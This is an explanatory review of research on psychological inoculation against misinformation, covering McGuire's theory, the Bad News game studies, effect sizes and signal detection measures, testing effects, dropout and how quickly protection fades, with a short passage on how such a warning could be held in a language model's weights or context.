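# How long psychological inoculation against manipulation lasts, and how boosters restore it, in people and in language models

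## What inoculation is and what it means for it to fade

Psychological inoculation prepares people to resist manipulation before they encounter it. They receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, a weakened example of the misleading message, and an explanation of what is wrong with it. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prompts the body to build defences against the real one. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, list successful trials against peer pressure to smoke, conspiracy theories and soda companies' arguments for sugar. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, recommend inoculation as a first line of defence but add that its effects fade over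 time and that people may need regular "boosters".

### McGuire's theory

The theory comes from the social psychologist William McGuire, who reported an early test of it in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). McGuire suspected that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding arguments against them. When everyone shares a belief, this works so well that hardly anyone hears a counterargument. It is as if the belief had been kept free of germs, and people hold it with great confidence but have no practice in defending it.

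McGuire had 168 students read short passages about four health truisms, including that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Some passages attacked a truism by developing two counterarguments. Others defended it by naming two counterarguments and refuting them. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged 12.44 when students had read nothing about a truism, 9.94 when they had read only the attack, and 12.16 when they had read the refutation before an attack that used the same two counterarguments.

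McGuire also tested an alternative to inoculation, a passage giving reasons in favour of the belief. It raised agreement to 13.48 when no attack followed, but after an attack agreement dropped to 10.54, barely better than with no defence at all. The strength of a belief before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold, so a researcher who wants to measure resistance has to include an attack.

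The refutation did not protect students when the attack used counterarguments that the passage had not dealt with. Those students scored 9.96. Two earlier studies had found protection against new arguments, but with gaps of two days and a week between defence and attack. McGuire guessed that people need some time to build up their own defences before the motivation to do so wears off.

Later researchers boiled the theory down to two parts. The warning produces what they call threat, a person's recognition that a belief is open to attack, and threat is supposed to supply the motivation to defend it. The advance refutation supplies the material. (How much of the lasting effect comes from motivation and how much from simply remembering the material is a matter of dispute.)

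### An example: the petition against the climate consensus

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) used both parts, a warning and a detailed refutation, in an online experiment with 2,167 people. The misinformation was real and came from the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project, whose website claims that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement that there is no evidence for catastrophic human-caused warming. The warning was that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that climate scientists disagree. The detailed refutation was that fewer than 1% of the petition's signatories have a background in climate science, and that the names include Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

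Participants estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, both before and after seeing the materials. Estimates fell by about 9 points among people who saw only the petition and rose by almost 20 among those who saw only a pie chart with the correct figure, 97%. When people saw the pie chart and then the petition, their estimates ended up about where they had started. Adding the warning and a brief general refutation between the chart and the petition preserved a gain of 6.5 points, and adding the detailed refutation as well preserved a gain of 12.7.

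Everyone in this experiment who received the inoculation also saw the pie chart. A fair estimate of the detailed inoculation's effect is therefore the difference between people who saw the chart, the inoculation and the petition and people who saw only the chart and the petition, which was about 13 points. Comparing the inoculated people with a group that only solved a word puzzle would mix the inoculation's protection with the chart's own effect.

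### Claims and techniques, reading and playing

Issue-based inoculation prepares people for a specific piece of misinformation. For example, learning that a petition lists the Spice Girls among its signatories helps people resist that petition, but not much else. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a method of misleading, such as emotional language or the use of "fake experts", on any topic.

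Cook and colleagues tested whether such knowledge carries over from one topic to another. The attack was a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space, a technique called false balance. The inoculation explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about scientific agreement. People who read only the article estimated the scientific consensus on climate change at 63.5% on average. People who had first read about tobacco estimated it at 70.0%, close to the 68.9% in a group that saw no misinformation.

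Technique-based inoculation is attractive to anyone who cannot predict the next false claim, because it applies broadly. It is also harder for people to use, since they have to notice the technique without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that the substantial evidence for better recognition comes from asking people about techniques directly, and people are never asked this in a social media feed.

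Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a refutation, and in active inoculation they produce something themselves, usually in a game. The best-known game is *Bad News*, which Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used alongside texts and videos in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Players learn about six common misinformation techniques by creating and spreading their own misinformation in a simulated social network, with humorous examples that make the flaws easy to see. Video has spread furthest, and more than 5 million YouTube users in the United States have seen inoculation videos as advertisements. Few studies have compared active and passive inoculation directly.

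Inoculation is sometimes confused with prebunking, a broader term for anything that counters misleading content before people meet it. Inoculation is the best-studied form of prebunking, but Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) note in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* that writers also use "prebunking" for bare warnings and labels, which contain no weakened example and no refutation. A finding that the effect of warning labels wears off within two weeks therefore does not by itself show how long inoculation lasts.

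Inoculation can fade only if it works in the first place, which for researchers means that it improves discernment, the ability to tell manipulative or false items from sound ones. Rejecting false headlines is not enough to show this, because a person who learns to distrust everything will also reject them. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people generally more suspicious.

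### Measuring the effect and its decay

The basic tool is a control group, meaning people who receive no inoculation, do an unrelated task instead, and face the same attack at the same time as everyone else. A control group matters even more when a study runs for weeks, because scores can drift for reasons unrelated to the intervention. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of participants getting used to the test. Suppose inoculated people rate false headlines at 2.0 for reliability today and 2.6 in a month, while the control group goes from 3.0 to 3.6. The gap is still 1.0, so the inoculation hasn't faded, even though the inoculated group's scores alone would suggest it had.

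Studies use different scales, so researchers convert the gap into an effect size. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{inoculated}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $M$ is a group's average and $SD_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, weighted by their size:

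$$SD_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)SD_1^2+(n_2-1)SD_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains that standardized effect sizes let researchers compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used a 9-point scale or a different measure.

The tobacco experiment can serve as a worked case. The averages were 70.0 and 63.5, and the standard deviations 27.9 and 21.8 in groups of 142 and 145 people, which gives a pooled value of about 25. So *d* is 6.5 divided by 25, or 0.26. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the inoculated people then score above the control group's average, where 50% would mean no effect. (Some papers print *d* with a minus sign, because successful inoculation lowers the ratings that people give to false items. Below, a positive *d* always means better resistance.)

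Decay is any decrease in this effect over time. Maertens and colleagues stress that they use the word only in this functional sense. The restriction is useful because memory researchers also use "decay" for one particular explanation of forgetting. Here, saying that an inoculation has decayed means only that *d* has become smaller, whatever the reason.

The natural way to express how much remains is the retention ratio:

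$$R(t) = \frac{d(t)}{d(0)}$$

where $d(0)$ is the effect straight after the inoculation and $d(t)$ the effect after a delay $t$. If *d* falls from 0.80 to 0.40, then *R* is 0.5 and half the effect is left. The ratio has to travel together with the effect sizes themselves. An inoculation that keeps 90% of a *d* of 0.20 protects people less than one that keeps half of 0.80. And when the first effect is close to zero the ratio becomes meaningless, since small errors in $d(0)$ then send *R* all over the place.

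A booster is a later intervention meant to restore or prolong the effect. It can be the original message again, a shorter version or some other reminder. To learn whether it helped, a researcher needs to compare boosted people with people who received only the first inoculation. If the only comparison group was never inoculated, the researcher can't separate the booster's effect from what remained of the first inoculation's effect.

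### Why "no longer significant" does not mean "gone"

Many papers instead describe fading as a change from a statistically significant effect to a nonsignificant one. By convention, a result is significant when *p*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the inoculation did nothing, is below 0.05. This probability depends on the size of the effect and also, heavily, on the number of people in the study.

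Someone who reads only the significance tests can rank two inoculations in the wrong order by how well they last. In one invented experiment, there are 100 inoculated people and 100 controls. Straight after the inoculation, *d* is 0.40 and *p* is about 0.005. A month later, half of each group has dropped out, as people in long studies do, and *d* is 0.36. The effect is still 90% of its original size, but with 50 people per group *p* is about 0.07, so it is no longer significant. In a second invented experiment, there are 1,000 people per group throughout, and *d* falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The effect has lost three quarters of its size but is still significant, because with groups that large *p* is about 0.03.

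Most psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant result misread it this way. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as evidence of no effect. Only 4% to 8% mentioned that the study might have missed a real effect.

In a study of the *Bad News* game, Maertens and colleagues found an effect of *d* = 0.78 straight after play and 0.24 nine days later (*p* = 0.061). The 95% confidence interval for the later effect, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from just below zero to 0.50, so the effect may have disappeared or the players may have kept more than half of it. The evidence that the effect shrank is much stronger, because the interval for the first measurement began at 0.54, above the top of the later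 one. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that a significant result next to a nonsignificant one does not show that the two differ, so researchers have to test the difference directly.

### Weights, context and fine-tuning

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can hold information in its weights or in its context, and inoculation could go into either. The weights are numerical values set by training. *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial by the AI company Anthropic, describes the facts that a model can recite unaided as baked into the weights. The context is the text available to the model when it replies, including instructions and the conversation so far, and Anthropic compares it to working memory. Putting a warning about manipulation in the context doesn't change the weights, and the warning can influence a reply only while it, or some summary of it, is still in the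 context. The "memory" features of some products also work this way. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, keeps files outside the context, and the model has to read them back in to use them. Fine-tuning is further training on additional examples, and it does change the weights. What a model learns from it carries over into every new conversation, but later training can change the weights again.

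Time alone does not make a language model forget if its weights stay fixed. The retention ratio still makes sense for a model, but *t* has to count something other than days, such as conversation turns or steps of later training. The practical questions for people are how long resistance lasts and what maintains it, and it is an open question whether the answers apply to models at all.

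## Designing a test that measures fading without interfering with it

Most inoculation studies don't measure fading, because researchers test people only once, right after the inoculation. Of the 42 studies (42,530 participants) in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 measured the effect immediately. Measuring fading requires a later test, but taking a test can itself make an inoculation last longer. A poor choice of headlines or a loss of participants can also make fading look slower or faster than it is.

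### What to measure

A researcher first has to decide what counts as resistance. The easiest outcome to measure is technique recognition, where people judge whether a post uses, say, emotional manipulation. A stricter test measures whether they can tell true claims from false ones. An even stricter test measures behaviour, meaning what people click on, share or buy when nobody has asked them to look out for anything.

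Success on one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee success on another. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* reports five studies with 7,286 people, who judged headlines based on real true and false stories. Some of the headlines were emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot it, but it didn't help them tell truth from falsehood unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. So even if people can still recognise a technique a month after watching such a video, they may not believe fewer falsehoods, and the video may never have had that effect.

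There is a good case for using technique recognition to study fading. It is the skill that inoculation teaches, so it is what people would forget. If inoculation barely changes an outcome at first, there is almost no effect left to track later. A health agency deciding whether to pay for a campaign would find measures of behaviour more useful. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody asks people about techniques in a social media feed, and this is just as true a month after inoculation. A study can measure both recognition and behaviour, as long as it uses the same measures at every delay.

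### Better judgement or more suspicion

Whatever outcome it measures, the test has to include sound items as well as manipulative ones. Suppose people label each post manipulative or sound. Calling a manipulative post manipulative is a hit, and calling a sound post manipulative is a false alarm. After an inoculation, their hit rate rises from 70% to 80%, and their false alarm rate rises from 30% to 42%. A researcher who showed them only manipulative posts would report the ten-point gain in hits as a success and miss the twelve-point rise in false alarms.

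Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the general readiness to raise the alarm. The usual measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, *d*′ ("d-prime", no relation to Cohen's *d*), captures discernment. The second, *c*, captures bias, and a negative value means that people are quick to call things manipulative.

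| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After, if only suspicion grew | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| After, if judgement improved | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

In the second row, *d*′ is unchanged, so people are no better at telling the posts apart. They have become more suspicious of everything, which increases both hits and false alarms.

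The formula for *d*′ assumes that people's impressions of both kinds of item follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers can avoid this assumption by collecting ratings on a scale, treating each point on the scale as a possible cut-off, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. The area under the resulting curve ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect discernment.

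Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. They concluded that the games mostly made players rate all news as less reliable. In one experiment with *Go Viral!*, discernment rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but also from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group. The largest data set, with 13,564 *Bad News* players, showed a small gain, from 0.88 to 0.91. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, discount this gain because the true headlines had been widely covered in the media, while the researchers had made up the false ones.

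By contrast, the meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues found better discernment and no general rise in suspicion. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Stafford finds this persuasive but hesitates because all the data come from the research group's own studies, so any flaw they share would affect the whole result. For instance, if the false items all carried unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting much better at judging real news.

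Researchers have found some gain in discernment outside that meta-analysis. Seabrooke and colleagues list 14 *Bad News* experiments. In six of them, discernment improved significantly in at least one group, though by only 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations in five of the six. The game probably produces a real but small gain in discernment, and growing suspicion explains part of the larger effect researchers see when they look only at false headlines. A study of fading has to measure discernment and suspicion separately at every delay, because one may outlast the other.

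### When the test becomes a booster

*Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known long-term evidence, from three experiments with *Bad News*. In the first two, people played either *Bad News* or Tetris. Before playing and straight afterwards, they rated the reliability of 18 misleading headlines and three true ones from 1 to 7. The first experiment began with 151 people, who took further tests after one, five and 13 weeks. The second began with 194, who took only one further test, after nine weeks.

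Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, give the average ratings of the misleading headlines for everyone who stayed to the end:

| | Before | Straight after | 1 week | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, Tetris | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.31 | – | 3.20 |
| Experiment 1, *Bad News* | 3.29 | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.48 | – | 2.49 |
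| Experiment 2, Tetris | 3.41 | 3.34 | – | – | 3.32 | – |
| Experiment 2, *Bad News* | 3.14 | 2.64 | – | – | 2.90 | – |

In the first experiment, the effect did not fade. Straight after the game, the *Bad News* players' ratings had fallen by 0.53 points more than the Tetris players', and 13 weeks later the difference was still 0.53. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives a difference of about 0.42 points straight after the game and 0.15 after nine weeks. About a third of the effect was left by then, and it was no longer statistically significant.

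The pretest matters because, by chance, the *Bad News* group in the second experiment was already more sceptical before it played. Someone who ignored the pretest and compared the two groups would see the gap shrink from 0.70 points to 0.42, and would conclude that 60% of the effect had survived.

The two experiments differ most obviously in the number of tests. Each time players in the first experiment rated headlines, they had a chance to recall and use what the game had taught them. Memory researchers call the benefit of such practice the testing effect. The comparison is imperfect, however, because people were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. Almost half the people in the first were 30 or older, whereas all but one of the 87 people with a recorded age in the second were between 18 and 24. Two of the three true headlines also differed. Players in the second experiment had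 also taken a test straight after the game, so even their result may overstate how long the effect lasts in people who take no test.

Another explanation for the lasting effect in the first experiment was that players remembered the headlines and repeated their earlier answers. Maertens and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, in which everyone played *Bad News* and then rated a new set of headlines a week later. (The total of 170 participants appears to combine 100 new players with 70 from the first experiment, who served as a comparison.) The new players' average rating of misleading headlines was 3.48 before the game, 2.83 straight after it and 2.79 a week later, so memory for particular answers cannot explain the effect at one week. The experiment had no Tetris group and no later test, so it is weaker evidence about the effect at 13 weeks.

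*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) examined whether testing people right after an inoculation affects how long it lasts. In the first study, which had 503 participants, some viewers of an inoculation video judged social media posts immediately afterward and again 48 hours later, while others judged posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, viewers who had taken the immediate test were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (*d* = .416, *p* = .007), but viewers who hadn't were no better than the control group (*d* = .010, *p* = .854).

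The two effect sizes are far apart, and Capewell and colleagues found a very similar pattern in a second study with 673 people and a game. Together, these findings are stronger evidence than a significant result beside a nonsignificant one would be alone. The size of the testing effect is less certain than its existence, because the interval around it is wide, roughly .1 to .7 (*p* = .007). The second study also found evidence that the immediate test worked by strengthening people's memory of the lesson. This is useful for prolonging protection, and Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, tried deliberately adding practice with feedback to a game. However, the testing effect also makes fading harder to measure.

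A control group corrects for only part of the effect of repeated testing. If both groups take the same tests, the researcher can subtract any change that comes from getting used to the headlines or the rating scale. But the tests also let the inoculated group practise its lesson, which the control group never had, so the benefit of that practice is counted as part of the inoculation's effect.

Researchers cannot assume that an extra test always helps. In experiments on eyewitness memory, people watch an event, receive misleading details about it and later take a memory test. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) explains that an additional test before the misleading details consistently makes people more likely to adopt them. In the paper's own experiments, the extra test increased or decreased susceptibility depending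 on the delay before the final test. Remembering an event is a different task from spotting manipulation, so these findings are weak evidence about the effect of a quiz after *Bad News*. They are still a reason to measure a test's effect instead of guessing how to correct for it.

### A separate group for each delay

The remedy is to test each person only once after the inoculation. Researchers randomly assign each person to the inoculation or the control task, and to a delay before the test. One inoculated group and one control group face the attack immediately, another pair faces it after ten days, another after 30 days, and so on. The retention ratio is the effect in a delayed pair divided by the effect in the immediate pair. Because no group has practiced before its test, the ratio reflects the effect of time alone.

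In the text-based study in their 2025 booster paper, Maertens and colleagues showed people the misleading climate petition either immediately, about ten days or about 30 days after the inoculation text or a control task. Each delay needs its own control group, because uninoculated people's scores can also change over a month.

A test before the inoculation seems less of a problem than one after it, though the evidence covers only immediate effects. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment in which Roozenbeek and colleagues gave one group of *Bad News* players a pretest and a posttest, and another group only a posttest. The groups' posttest scores did not differ significantly. A pretest comes before there is any lesson to rehearse, and as the Tetris comparison shows, it lets researchers correct for groups that happen to start at different levels. Researchers could give the pretest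 to a random half of each group to check whether it affects scores at later delays.

The delays should bracket the period in which the researcher expects the effect to shrink. Maertens and colleagues chose ten and 30 days because an earlier study led by Maertens had found no significant fading after a week, while some other researchers thought fading was detectable after two. Maertens's team expected the effect to survive at ten days and to be gone at 30. A researcher who runs only one late test, as in the nine-week experiment, cannot tell whether the effect shrank in the first few days or held up for two months and then collapsed. Capewell and colleagues' result makes early fading a serious possibility, at least for people who take no immediate test, and suggests that one of the delays should be as short as two days.

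It also helps to set the delays in advance. In the first *Bad News* experiment, Maertens and colleagues decided later to add the tests at five and 13 weeks, and they openly reported this as a change to their preregistered plan, which is recorded before data collection. Extending a study is legitimate, but researchers may be more inclined to do it when the first results look good. The long follow-ups in the literature would then come mostly from experiments in which the effect happened to be strong.

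### Choosing the test items

People may remember their answers if they see the same headlines at every test, but new headlines may be easier or harder to judge. In the third *Bad News* experiment, the average rating of misleading headlines barely changed when the researchers switched to a new set, but ratings for individual techniques moved a lot in both directions. Between the test straight after the game and the one a week later, the rating for the headline that used emotional language rose by 0.74 points, and the rating for the one that impersonated a public figure or organisation fell by 0.59. With only one headline per technique, a researcher could easily have concluded that the lesson on emotional language had worn off while the lesson on impersonation had grown stronger, when the more likely explanation is that the headlines differed.

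The usual solution is counterbalancing. Half the participants see set A first and set B later, and the other half see them in the reverse order, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Without it, a difference between sets can look like an effect of the inoculation. One *Bad News* study with 1,002 people in India stood out for its gain in discernment (*d* = 0.45), but everyone saw the two sets in the same order, one before the game and the other after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Neither discernment (*d* = 0.04) nor suspicion changed. Their sample was smaller and they recruited it differently, so the headlines may not explain the whole difference between the results. Still, a study of fading that always used the harder set last would make the effect appear to fade even if it hadn't.

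Researchers should choose the true headlines just as carefully, but they have often neglected to. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports two large experiments with the game *Bad News*. In the first, the game slightly lowered people's trust in real news. In the second, it lowered trust in one set of real headlines and raised trust in the other. Two or three true headlines are far too few to average out such differences. People should also be about as unsure of the true headlines as of the false ones, because if nearly everybody recognises the true ones from the start, discernment has little room to improve.

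This weakness limits what we can learn about fading from the dispute over suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the delayed tests in the first two *Bad News* experiments. In the first, players' discernment averaged 0.88 both before the game and across the four tests after it, but their suspicion rose straight after the game and was still higher at one, five and 13 weeks. In the second, suspicion rose at first, but after nine weeks it no longer differed significantly from its starting level. On this reading, the experiments measured how long people stay suspicious, and repeated tests prolonged the suspicion.

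But the reanalysis relies on only 58 and 54 *Bad News* players and on three true headlines per test. One headline in the first experiment was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, which few people can have doubted. Maertens and colleagues call the ratings of real news unreliable because there were so few items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also analyzed the *Bad News* and Tetris groups separately and did not test whether they changed by different amounts.

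The averages in the supplement fit the explanation of pure suspicion less well than the reanalysis suggests. After 13 weeks, trust in false headlines had fallen by 0.53 points more among *Bad News* players than among Tetris players, but trust in true headlines had fallen by only 0.15 points more. Pure suspicion should lower both by similar amounts, although ratings near the top of a scale don't always move as freely as ratings in the middle. Some discernment may have lasted, but three headlines are too few to confirm it.

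The meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues has less bearing on delayed tests. Its overall result, which combines 33 experiments, concerns whether people become more discerning. This gives researchers more reason to expect an initial gain that could fade, but no estimate of how fast it fades.

### How many people a study needs

Separate groups are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, a study that compares two groups needs about

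$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That is about 100 people per group for *d* = 0.40 and 400 for *d* = 0.20. By this formula, the second *Bad News* experiment, with about 55 people per group at nine weeks, had an 80% chance of detecting only effects of about 0.53 or more. (The pretest improved the odds by removing some of the differences between individuals, but how much depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree.) An effect that had shrunk to a third of its original size could easily have escaped notice.

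Showing that an effect has faded takes far more people than showing that it exists, since the researcher has to compare two uncertain effects with each other. With separate groups, detecting a drop of size $\Delta$ requires about

$$n \approx \frac{31.4}{\Delta^2}$$

people in each of four groups: inoculated and control, immediate and delayed. For a drop from 0.40 to 0.20 this comes to 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total. If the researchers instead test the same people twice, and the scores at the two times correlate at 0.7, they need only about 235 people in each of two groups, or 470 in total. It is easy to see why so many researchers test the same people repeatedly. The cheaper study gives a precise answer to a different question, namely how fast the effect fades in people who have just practised the lesson.

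The study must also allow for dropout, since only 57% of those who started the second *Bad News* experiment completed the test at nine weeks. If a similar share returned in the four-group design, each delayed group would have to start with nearly 1,400 people to finish with 785, and the whole study would need about 4,300. Each additional delay would require another inoculated group and another control group.

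Researchers without the resources for this can study fewer delays more precisely, say two instead of five, or use a pretest to reduce noise. They can also test everyone repeatedly but keep one additional inoculated group, with its own controls, that takes only the final test. If the inoculation effect at the final test is similar in both inoculated groups, the repeated tests probably had little influence on the results. If it differs, as it did in Capewell and colleagues' studies, the shape of the measured curve is partly due to the repeated tests.

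### People who leave

Recruiting extra people keeps the sample large enough when participants drop out, but it doesn't correct for some kinds of people dropping out more than others. In the second *Bad News* experiment, heavy news consumers made up 57% of those who started and 68% of those who finished, and the share with a strong interest in politics rose from 44% to 51%. If such people remember lessons about misinformation better, the nine-week result overstates how much of the effect the original group would have retained.

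The greatest danger is that inoculated people and controls drop out for different reasons. People who found the inoculation game tedious might skip the follow-up, while controls, who played Tetris, would not have that reason to leave. The inoculated group would then consist increasingly of people who enjoyed the lesson and absorbed it, and the effect would seem to hold steady even as it faded in those who had left. In the first *Bad News* experiment, 33 of 151 people dropped out. Maertens and colleagues found that age, education, politics, social media use and several other traits did not significantly predict who stayed. They did not include which game a person had played, so their analysis can't rule out that the two groups dropped out for different reasons, although the final groups of 58 and 60 were almost equal in size.

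In a design with separate groups, dropout also undermines the comparison between delays. Hardly anyone drops out between the inoculation and an immediate test, but many people do over two months. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who take the late test are no longer a random selection. Researchers can compare the pretest scores of those who stayed and those who left, separately for each group and delay. They can also recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, for example that the inoculation had stopped working for all of them.

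Researchers exclude some participants, usually for rushing or not paying attention. They should set the exclusion rules in advance so that they can't choose whichever rule gives the most favorable result. Seabrooke and colleagues preregistered that they would exclude people who finished exceptionally fast, reported technical problems or admitted to not completing the game, but no one met these criteria. They did replace four participants whom the survey software had flagged as likely bots, and they disclosed that this rule was not in their plan.

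In a study with a control group, excluding people who did not finish the game can bias the comparison. The researcher cannot make the same exclusion in the control group, because nobody knows which of the Tetris players would have given up on *Bad News*. In a study without a control group, the exclusion is easy to defend.

In an invented example, researchers offer an inoculation game to 200 people and give another 200 an unrelated task. Of those offered the game, 120 finish it and 80 quit in the first minute. The finishers are careful readers who, without the game, would have rated the reliability of false headlines at 3.0, while the quitters would have rated it at 3.6. The game lowers the finishers' ratings by 0.5 and doesn't change the quitters' ratings. The control group contains both kinds of people in the same proportions, so its average rating is 3.24.

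If the researchers analyse everyone to whom they offered the game (an intention-to-treat analysis), the average is 2.94 and the effect is 0.30. An agency should use this figure to estimate what it gains by offering the game to the public, since many people will quit. If the researchers compare only the finishers with the whole control group, the average is 2.50 and the effect appears to be 0.74. This is neither the effect of offering the game nor the effect of playing it, because it includes the effect of the finishers' careful reading. To estimate the effect of playing, the researchers can divide the intention-to-treat effect of 0.30 by the share of people who finished, 0.6, which gives the correct 0.50. This calculation is valid only if the game has no effect on people who quit.

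The mistake grows when the researchers measure fading. Suppose that a month later the game's effect on the finishers has halved, from 0.50 to 0.25. The intention-to-treat effect also halves, from 0.30 to 0.15, and both give the correct retention ratio of 0.5. Comparing finishers with the whole control group gives 0.74 at first and 0.49 a month later, a retention ratio of 0.66. This ratio is too high because the finishers are still careful readers, and the comparison includes their carefulness in the protection that seems to have lasted.

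## Estimating how long protection lasts

Researchers have often expected an inoculation to get stronger before it fades. The idea goes back to McGuire, who in 1962 defended health truisms to students, then attacked the truisms immediately for some students and after two days or a week for others. Passages that only gave reasons for a belief stopped protecting it soonest. Refutations protected beliefs for longer against the counterarguments they addressed. Against new counterarguments, refutations worked better after two days than immediately, but that gain had faded after a week. This fitted McGuire's earlier guess that people need time to build their own defences.

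Almost fifty years later, Banas and Rains pooled the accumulated experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. Average resistance was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and lower after more than two weeks, rather than rising and then falling as predicted. This does not refute McGuire's result, which concerned only new counterarguments, but it leaves little support for the general advice to wait for resistance to build after an inoculation.

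Two weeks has since become a common answer to the question of how long inoculation lasts. Bruns and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe the effects of inoculation as relatively stable over time but also cite meta-analytic work for a decline after about two weeks. That figure is less certain than it sounds, because a meta-analysis of delays mostly compares different studies, which used different topics, messages and participants. If the researchers who waited longest also used the weakest messages, resistance would look lower after two weeks even if nobody had forgotten anything. To measure the decline, researchers need to give the same inoculation to many people and vary only the delay.

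### The same inoculation at different delays

Maertens and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper on boosters, which reports five studies with 11,759 people in the United States. The first study used a text about the climate petition, the second used *Bad News*, and the other three used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants later received a booster. The effect sizes below compare people who received only the original inoculation with people who received none. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

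| | Straight after | 8 or 9 days | 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Study 1) | 0.739 (0.576 to 0.902) | 0.384 (0.209 to 0.558) | 0.281 (0.094 to 0.468) |
| Game (Study 2) | 0.779 (0.538 to 1.020) | 0.244 (−0.012 to 0.500) | not significant |
| Video (Study 5) | 0.295 (0.229 to 0.361) | – | 0.230 (0.093 to 0.367) |

The text study has the cleanest design because each person took only one test after the inoculation. Participants estimated the scientific consensus on climate change before the inoculation and again after seeing the misleading petition. In the delayed groups, the petition typically came 8 or 29 days after the inoculation. With no delay, the petition lowered the control group's average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%, while the inoculated group's average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

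Maertens and colleagues found a significant effect after a month (*p* = .009), although they had expected not to. A Bayesian analysis gave weaker evidence of an effect. The data at 29 days were only about twice as likely if the inoculation still had an effect as if it had none, compared with almost 900 times as likely at eight days.

The published intervals also allow a rough test of whether the effect shrank. It fell by 0.355 between the first test and day eight, a drop that would be unlikely by chance alone (*p* ≈ .004). It fell by another 0.103 between day eight and day 29, but a drop of that size could easily be noise (*p* ≈ .43). Most of the detectable loss therefore came in the first eight days, and the effect may or may not have kept falling after that.

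It is less clear what was fading, because the 0.739 combines the effect of learning a fact with the effect of being ready for an attack on it. The inoculated group read the correct figure for the scientific consensus, 97%, on the same page as the warning about the petition, while the control group only sorted words. Inoculated people gave higher estimates after seeing the petition than they had at the start, as one would expect of people who had just learned the right number. Someone who remembered "97%" a month later could do well on this test without remembering anything about fake petitions. A third group that read only the fact, and saw the petition at the same delays, would have shown how much of the lasting effect was resistance.

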